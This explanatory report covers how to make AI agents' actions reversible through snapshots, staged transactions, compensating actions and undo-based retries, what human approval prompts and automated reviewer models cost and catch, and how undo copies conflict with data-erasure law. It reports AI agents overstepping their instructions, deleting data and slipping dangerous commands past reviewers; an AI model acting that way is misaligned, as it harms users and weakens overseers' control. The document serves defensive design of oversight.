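The most direct way to make an agent's work reversible is to copy the whole system before each step. This full snapshot saves all the files and sometimes the memory of running programs. Larger systems take longer to copy, even if the agent then changes only a single line.

Boyang Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a system that runs harmless commands directly, blocks a list of destructive ones, and copies the project folder before running any other command. If the command fails, the system restores the copy. The one operation Yan timed, installing a Python package in a project of about 250 MB, took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds with the copy. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is 39% of 4.69.

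A copy-on-write snapshot avoids most of the copying. To take one, the file system records only where each block of data is, which takes almost no time however large the disk is. It then writes later changes to new blocks and leaves the old ones unchanged, so the snapshot still points to the earlier version.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. Its system, Planarian, runs an agent's local tools in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. It takes copy-on-write snapshots of the files and saves only the memory that has changed since the previous snapshot. The table shows how much longer tasks took than without snapshots.

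| Workload | Full snapshots | Planarian |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks in a terminal | 20% | 1% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | 59% | Under 3% |
| 50 database tasks, with undo for the database too | Not tested | 3% |

In the terminal tasks, both methods took a snapshot after every tool call. Planarian's figures are low partly because it takes snapshots while the language model is producing its next message, when the tools are mostly idle. A faster model would leave less idle time for snapshots. Guo and colleagues also replayed recorded runs, which makes the comparison fair but can't show whether agents act differently when they can undo their actions.

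### Holding changes back until the end

A staged transaction keeps an agent's changes private until the whole task has been checked, then applies or discards them all. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea from databases to agents. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, and its emails and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the steps together, so it can detect, for example, that a message to a chat channel includes something the agent took from a file of passwords five steps earlier.

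Cordon rolls back quickly because it only has to discard the shadow copy. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, or 179 milliseconds including the failed step and a check that work could resume. Restoring the files with Git took 11 milliseconds but typically left 73 differences behind.

Across 45 tasks, the average time was 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds with it when the approver said yes to everything. Waiting for approval took roughly 12 of those 31 seconds. Excluding the waits, Cordon's own work took up 22% to 23% of the measured time, but tasks still finished about a quarter faster than they did without Cordon.

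Agents were faster with Cordon because they made fewer calls to the model. Chen, Dong and colleagues attribute this to Cordon stopping risky work early, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the agents made the fewest calls when the approver allowed everything. All 45 tasks contained a risky action. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, but the study doesn't report how long they took.

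### Undoing outside effects in reverse order

An outbox doesn't help when the next step depends on a reply from outside the system. An agent can't book a hotel to match a flight until it knows which flight it has. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described an alternative, the saga, in which each step takes effect at once but has a compensating action ready. If a step fails, the program compensates for the earlier ones in reverse, as the RAC system does, because later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that opened a customer account and placed an order through it has to cancel the order before closing the account.

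Planarian makes an AI agent's database changes reversible. It saves a row's old values before changing it, and refuses any request it couldn't reverse. The extra work made each database call take 1.3 times as long, but added less than 0.3% to the total time because the calls were short. The method assumes that nobody else is changing the agent's part of the database. If someone else is, it could erase their edits.

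Databases are an easy case, since restoring the old values brings a row back exactly. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from failures, lists an international bank transfer as an action that can only be compensated for, and an urgent pager alert as irreversible. For the transfer, *c* could include bank fees and a loss on the exchange rate, which may cost far more than the computing.

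### Is the cost of failure infinite?

Boyang Yan defends the 1.8-second delay by arguing that if an agent brings down a production database, the cost of recovery is "essentially infinite" in comparison. Taken literally, this would justify any precaution, however unlikely the mistake, and the safest choice would be never to run the agent. But real losses are finite, as when PocketOS had its weekend disrupted but got its production database back within three days.

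Copying can be worthwhile even if the possible loss is finite. Suppose somebody is waiting for the agent and their time is worth $60 an hour. A delay of 1.82 seconds then costs 3 cents. If one command in 100,000 causes a mistake that the copy would reverse, copying is worthwhile when the average loss from such a mistake is more than about $3,000. If one command in 10,000 does, the threshold is about $300.

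The weak point is *r*, the chance that the undo works. Yan's system restores the copy when a command reports an error and discards it otherwise, so a command that deletes the wrong folder without an error can't be undone. Yan also acknowledges that the copy can't reverse actions in outside services. If the production database is on another company's servers, *r* is zero, and the delay is wasted however large the loss.

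### What an agent gains from undo

Besides limiting damage, undo can help an agent finish its work. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repair failing cloud services. The system records the state of the service, tries a repair of up to 20 commands, and reverses them if the service's health gets worse, so it can then try something else. It refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

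The researchers tested how much undo contributed by removing it and running the system again on the same 13 simulated failures. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of failures repaired.

| Version | Repaired, out of 13 | Average time | Average cost | Cost per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 s | $0.16 | $1.06 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 s | $0.93 | $4.03 |
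| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 s | $0.88 | $1.27 |

The extra time came from retrying. When the system retried, undo made it faster, slightly cheaper and three times as successful, because without undo each failed repair left the service harder to fix. The agent can find out whether its diagnosis was right only by trying the repair, and undo lets it reverse the damage from a failed attempt while keeping what it learned.

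Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the model was GPT-4o, from 2024. A stronger model would probably get more repairs right the first time and gain less from undo. A failed attempt can also do harm before it is undone. In one of the researchers' examples, a bad repair raises the severity of the failure from 15 to 30 on their scale before the system returns it to 15. Customers who tried to use the service in between still got errors.

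Guo and colleagues found a similar benefit when an agent could return to earlier points in video games. Its score was 15 times as high in a Mario game and 1.4 times as high in two others. Some of this gain did not come from undo, however. The agent also beat the ordinary one when the system took snapshots but did not let it return to them, possibly because taking snapshots changed the game's timing.

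### Storage, delay and blocked colleagues

Copy-on-write snapshots take up little space until someone deletes data. If an agent deletes 100 GB of old files to save on storage, the snapshot keeps all 100 GB until it expires, so the deletion saves nothing until then. Keeping the copy may also conflict with a legal duty to delete the data.

Asking for approval delays an agent by more than the few seconds a person needs to decide, because someone has to see the request first. If an agent makes 720 requests in a month and each waits ten minutes to be seen, the agent sits idle for 120 hours.

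Others may have to wait too. While Planarian takes a snapshot or rolls back, no new tool call can start. STRATUS lets only one agent change the system at a time, and its 20-command limit also restricts how long the others wait. These waits are short, but a plan that needs a person's approval can stay half done for days. If an agent reserves the only large meeting room on Friday but needs a manager to approve the catering, nobody else can use the room until the manager answers on Monday. Crashes can also leave work half done. If one interrupts a command, Cordon may leave the task for a person to review because it can't determine how far the command got.

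Doing a task reversibly also tends to take more steps. If an agent moves files to a backup disk instead of deleting them, somebody has to delete them from that disk later.

### What approval prompts cost

A program can check an action against written rules in under ten microseconds, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026). In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds in total. That is about 8 seconds per action, roughly a million times as long as the automated check. They blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond their requests.

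People approve fewer unsafe requests when a prompt includes more context, but they take longer to decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. With a conventional prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds and people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With prompts that also showed the user's original instructions and the agent's earlier steps, decisions took 33 to 39 seconds and people approved 24% to 33%. They also rejected about 13% of legitimate requests, compared with 8% for the conventional prompt.

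The volunteers made only 12 decisions each and knew that judging requests was the task. Programmers who see prompts all day behave differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm slip one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the research on how people get used to warnings. The testers may have cared less than usual, though, because they weren't working on their own projects.

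Many people stop reading approval prompts or turn them off. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, automatic approval by the user contributed to the problem, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

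### What products do instead

Since August 2026, a second model has by default reviewed the agent's actions in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. This "auto mode" is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps too.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. In an earlier, smaller test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, after which the agent usually has to retry once by another route. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

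OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the reviewing model approves 713 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. In tests with artificial cases of overeager behaviour, including irreversible operations, the reviewer caught 90%. Like Anthropic's figures, these come from the company that sells the product.

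Users can also set rules in advance. In Ting Yan's study, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still saw an average of 11 prompts, compared with 18 for people who approved every action separately. They didn't reliably save time, and they blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by about 20 percentage points. When the assistant wanted to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 59% of those whose rules led to a prompt approved the deletion, compared with 35% of people who approved every action separately. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

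Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Devin as one of them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so people seem to take plans more seriously. But a plan may not reveal everything. The developer whose old copy was full of links to the live project would have seen nothing wrong with a plan that said "Delete the old copy."

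Cutting the number of prompts helps only if the important ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with every prompt. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. Sorting actions by reversibility isn't enough by itself. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, it led to pauses about as often as asking before every change did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should at least show whether the user could recover from the action.

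### A monthly budget for one agent

In the illustrative budget below, the prompt counts and catch rates are close to those in the studies above, but the losses are made up.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and 720 of them would trigger an approval prompt. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour takes 15 seconds to answer each one, so each prompt costs $0.25 and all 720 cost $180. Without these prompts, the agent makes two harmful mistakes a month that lose $400 each on average. Of that $800, $500 comes from actions that a backup could reverse and $300 from irreversible ones, such as emails to the wrong customer.

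| Policy | Monthly cost | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 720, attentively (catches 45%) | $180 | $360 | $180 |
| Approve all 720, out of habit (catches 14%) | $180 | $112 | −$68 |
| Backups, plus careful approval of 80 irreversible actions | $68 | $480 | $412 |
| Automated reviewer (catches 83%) | $20 | $664 | $644 |

Under the third policy, backups cost $20. Someone notices a mistake in time in 60% of cases, and restoration then works 90% of the time, which saves 0.6 × 0.9 × $500 = $270. Reviewing each of the 80 irreversible actions for 36 seconds costs another $48 and catches 70% of the mistakes among them, which saves $210.

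If approval prompts take $180 of a person's time a month and the agent's mistakes would otherwise lose $800, blanket approval costs more than it saves when the person catches fewer than 22.5% of the mistakes (180/800 = 0.225). At a 14% catch rate, approval saves money only if the mistakes would otherwise lose more than about $1,290 a month. At 5%, the threshold is $3,600. The $180 covers only the time spent on the prompts, not the agent's waiting or the person's difficulty returning to other work.

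The office could also combine these methods. The automated reviewer lets through $136 of losses, $85 of them reversible. Backups would cost $20 and save about $46 of the reversible losses, so they are still worth having. Careful approval of the 80 irreversible actions would cost $48 and save at most $36 of the $51 in irreversible losses, so it isn't worth adding. Even $36 is probably too high, because people may overlook the same mistakes as the reviewer. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those.

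Under the same assumptions, careful approval becomes worthwhile again if irreversible mistakes would cost more than about $400 a month without any checks. One mistaken $5,000 payment each year would exceed that amount.

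## Undo copies and the legal duty to delete data

Backups let an office undo an agent's actions, but they also retain people's personal details. If an agent deletes a customer's record at her request and the office can undo the deletion, the office still has a copy. Data protection law can require that no copy remain.

### What the law requires

The main European text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, so an office is responsible if its agent deletes a record or keeps a copy.

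Article 5 of the GDPR applies even if nobody complains. A controller may hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation), and may keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose lasts (storage limitation). An office that stores every snapshot forever in case an agent made a mistake would struggle to meet either rule. But Article 32 requires controllers to be able to restore data after an incident, so having no backups could also break the law.

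Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases, for instance if the controller no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from the Irish regulator, lists the exceptions. A controller can keep data that it needs for:

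- freedom of expression and information;
- a legal obligation, a task in the public interest or official authority;
- public health;
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics;
- legal claims.

The exceptions don't cover keeping data just to be able to undo a mistake. They still matter to an agent, because deleting too much can also be unlawful. If tax law requires the office to keep a customer's invoices, the agent should delete her marketing profile but keep the invoices.

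Article 12(3) gives the controller one month to tell the person what it has done about the request. The controller can take up to two more months if the request is complex or it has received many requests, but it must tell the person about the extension within the first month. During that time it can check who is asking and whether an exception applies, although it still has to avoid undue delay. It can also restrict the data under Article 18, so nobody uses the record while the controller decides. Restriction is much like quarantining a file, so there is still a limited case for waiting to learn more before deleting.

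An organization that deletes a person's data on request must also tell the person it has done so. *Failure to respect the rights of individuals* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, describes a €300,000 fine on the recruitment and engineering firm EXTIA. The firm received 265 erasure requests in 2024. It left 12 unprocessed, failed to tell 166 people the outcome, and told another 27 late. During the proceedings it deleted the outstanding data and informed most of the people it had left without an answer. EXTIA argued that its systems had automatically deleted many of the candidates' data, but CNIL held that it still had to inform them. An AI agent would make the same mistake if it correctly erased a customer's record but closed the ticket without writing to the customer.

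### What regulators accept for backups

Article 17 doesn't mention backups, and regulators have dealt with them in different ways. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, launched a coordinated action on erasure in March 2025. Thirty-two authorities took part, and 764 controllers answered their questions. The EDPB published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

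Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for erasure requests that affected backups and waited until a newer backup overwrote the old one. In the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), the German authorities report that some German controllers never removed personal data from backups and had nothing in place to stop deleted data from returning when they restored one.

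The replies may understate the problem. In four countries, between 0.6% and 14% of the controllers contacted replied, and one suggested reason was that the others had no procedure to describe. About 70% of those that replied received fewer than ten erasure requests a year, so few of them can have had much practice at combining an erasure with a restore.

The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable, because the backup has to stay intact to be useful after an attack. In that case, the controller should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to the restored system. The report doesn't specify how long a backup copy can be kept before the delay in erasure becomes "undue", and suggests further guidance.

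British guidance is more definite. *Right to erasure*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that data must be erased from backups as well as live systems. But the data can stay in a backup until it is overwritten on the usual schedule, if the controller puts it "beyond use" and tells the person clearly what will happen to it. According to datenschutz notizen's summary of the ICO's conditions, the controller must not use the data in any way that affects the person, must not give other organisations access to it, must keep it secure, and must commit to deleting it permanently once that is possible. An agent that searches old snapshots for a former customer's phone number would break the first condition.

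The positions of other regulators described here come from secondary sources. TechTarget, citing a vendor's blog, reports that CNIL let controllers leave a record in a backup if they told the person when the backup would expire. According to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, the Polish regulator said in November 2025 that controllers must delete the data from backups too, and should choose backup systems that make this possible. Denmark's regulator requires deletion from backups where it is technically feasible. NJORD Law Firm says Danish advisers had long recommended leaving most backups untouched because repeatedly editing a backup might corrupt it, which they considered a greater risk than keeping one person's data until the backup expired.

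California's Delete Act of 2023 covers data brokers, firms that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state platform called DROP. Since August, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, delete the data of anyone who has asked, and keep deleting whatever they later collect about that person. To do this, they have to keep a record of who asked. The ICO, by contrast, treats the British right as covering only data that the controller holds when the request arrives, so a shop can start a new record if the customer returns.

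California's general privacy regulations also explicitly let a business postpone deleting data from a backup until it restores the backup to an active system or next uses the data for a sale, disclosure or other commercial purpose.

### A record that comes back

Suppose an office takes a snapshot of its customer database every night and keeps each one for 90 days. On day 0, a customer asks the office to erase their data, and no exception applies.

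| Day | Event | Last copy expires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The night's snapshot includes her record. In the afternoon the agent deletes the record and tells her that the last backup copy will expire on day 90. | Day 90 |
| 30 | The one-month limit for replying passes. The office has met it. | Day 90 |
| 40 | A fault damages the database and the newer snapshots. Someone restores the snapshot from day 0, and her record returns. | No fixed date |
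| 41 | The nightly snapshot copies her record again. | No fixed date |
| 60 | The office's marketing agent emails her. She complains, and the office deletes the record a second time. | Day 150 |

The office promised that the last copy would be gone by day 90, but the copy made on the night of day 60 lasts until day 150. If she had never complained, the nightly snapshots would have kept renewing the copy indefinitely.

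The office used the backup properly when it restored the database, but it should have deleted her record again before putting the system back into use. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, for example, any personal data it had erased in those three months would have come back too.

### Keeping deleted data deleted

The most direct remedy is a suppression list, which records each erasure so that the office can repeat it after a restore. The list has to be stored outside the database. Otherwise, restoring the snapshot from day 0 would also restore the list as it was before the customer's request. In its inspection form, *Spørgeskema i forbindelse med tilsynsbesøg*, Denmark's regulator asks how a controller keeps deleted data from returning with a backup, and how it protects the deletion logs that it will have to run again.

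A suppression list still holds data about people who asked to be deleted. The office can store a hash, or scrambled form, of each email address, but anyone who obtains the list can hash an address they suspect and look for a match. Each entry also needs a date. If the customer opened a new account on day 20 and the office re-entered it after the restore, a list without dates would delete that account too. The list works only if someone applies it before the restored system sends any emails. An agent that can restore a snapshot with a single tool call could easily skip this step, so the restore tool should apply the list automatically.

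Shortening the recovery window is simpler. If snapshots had been kept for only 30 days, the copy from day 0 would have expired before day 40. That would have prevented anyone from restoring the deleted record, but also from using the copy to repair the database. A shorter window lowers *q*, the chance that somebody notices a mistake in time, for every record in the system, including those of customers who never asked for a deletion.

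A third method gives each person's data its own encryption key. The office keeps the keys apart from the database and destroys the customer's key when she asks for erasure. Every copy of her encrypted data, including those in snapshots, becomes unreadable at once. The restore on day 40 would bring back her data only as scrambled text. The office can keep 90-day snapshots for everything else while her data becomes unrecoverable within days.

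The keys then raise the same problem as the data. If the office backs them up for 90 days, somebody can restore her key along with her record. If it doesn't back them up, a fault in the key store could make every customer's data unreadable. Destroying a key is also far more dangerous for an agent to do than deleting a row. If the agent confuses two customers called Sophia Silva and destroys the wrong key, nobody will be able to read the snapshots of that customer's record. Waiting a week before destroying a key would give people some time to notice the mistake. Destroying the key also doesn't affect readable copies elsewhere, such as a spreadsheet that the agent exported in March. Encryption that is secure now may not always be, though this matters less for a snapshot that expires in 90 days than for a permanent archive.

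Agents create many such copies themselves. So that a deletion can be undone, an agent's log may save the row's old values, and the log then contains the deleted data. The agent's conversation may also repeat the customer's name and complaint. The office can keep these logs in a separate store with a short expiry date, and have them refer to customers by number instead of copying their details. The logs are then less useful for working out what the agent did wrong. Names will still appear in free text, and the office has one more place to search when an erasure request arrives. Controllers already find this hard. The EDPB reports that one controller thought emails were outside the scope of erasure by default.

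Quarantine can also work within these rules. When a retention period ends, one controller uses a tool to move a person's data from all its systems to a separate system that employees can't access. The data is permanently erased a month later, so the deletion can be undone until then. The EDPB calls this method an "interesting solution". A controller that did the same after an erasure request would still have to show that the extra month wasn't an undue delay.

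### An order to keep deleted conversations

A court can also require a company to keep data that its users want deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the news publishers suing OpenAI argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete.

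OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business users of OpenAI's programming interface, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-data-retention agreements. On 9 October Judge Wang approved the parties' agreement to end the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

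The argument for ordering OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise delete resembles Arrow and Fisher's argument for preserving wilderness. Nobody yet knew which conversations would matter to the case, and OpenAI could not recover them once they were gone. But the order gave the publishers the option of using the conversations as evidence by reducing the privacy of millions of users who were not parties to the case.

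In Europe, the legal-obligation exception to the duty to delete data covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so a controller facing such an order from the United States might have to rely on the exception for legal claims instead.

An office can't be certain that its snapshots will expire on schedule, or that it can destroy encryption keys as planned, because a lawsuit might oblige it to keep them. A short recovery window still limits how much data exists when an order arrives. For example, OpenAI could not preserve conversations that it had already erased by 13 May.

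### Counting the risk to the person described

For the office, a copy of a deleted record has an option value, because it can restore the record if the deletion proves to be a mistake. For the person described, the copy is a continuing risk. It may leak, or return to use as it did on day 40. The rule for keeping an undo available should include both:

p × q × r × L > c + b × H.

Here *b* is the chance that the copy leaks or returns to use before it expires, and *H* is the harm this would do to the person.

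Suppose an agent tidies a customer database, and 2% of its deletions are mistakes that cost $500 each. People notice half of the mistakes within 30 days and 80% within 90, and restoration works 90% of the time. Over 90 days, there is a 0.5% chance, spread evenly, that deleted data will leak or return when it shouldn't, which would do $1,000 of harm.

| Copy kept for | Expected loss avoided | Storage | Expected harm to the customer | Net gain to the office alone | Net gain counting both |
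|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 days | $4.50 | $0.03 | $1.67 | $4.47 | $2.80 |
| 90 days | $7.20 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $7.10 | $2.10 |

An office that counts only its own gains will keep the copy for 90 days, but 30 days is better once it counts the customer's risk. If a leak of the record would do more than about $2,700 of harm, even 30 days is too long. Customers can also benefit from a copy, since an agent's mistake may erase an order history or a warranty they need. *L* should therefore include their losses as well as the office's.

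Once the office has confirmed who made an erasure request and found the right record, the deletion is very unlikely to be a mistake. If the chance of a mistake, *p*, falls from 2% to 0.1%, keeping a copy for 30 days avoids an expected loss of about 23 cents but adds an expected harm of $1.67. The case for keeping an undo copy is therefore weakest for erasure requests, which are also where the law is most likely to forbid one.

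The office can't refuse a valid deletion request on the grounds that a copy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because Article 17 has no such exception. Comparing benefits and drawbacks helps only with choices that the law leaves open, such as how long to keep routine snapshots and whether to give each customer a separate key.
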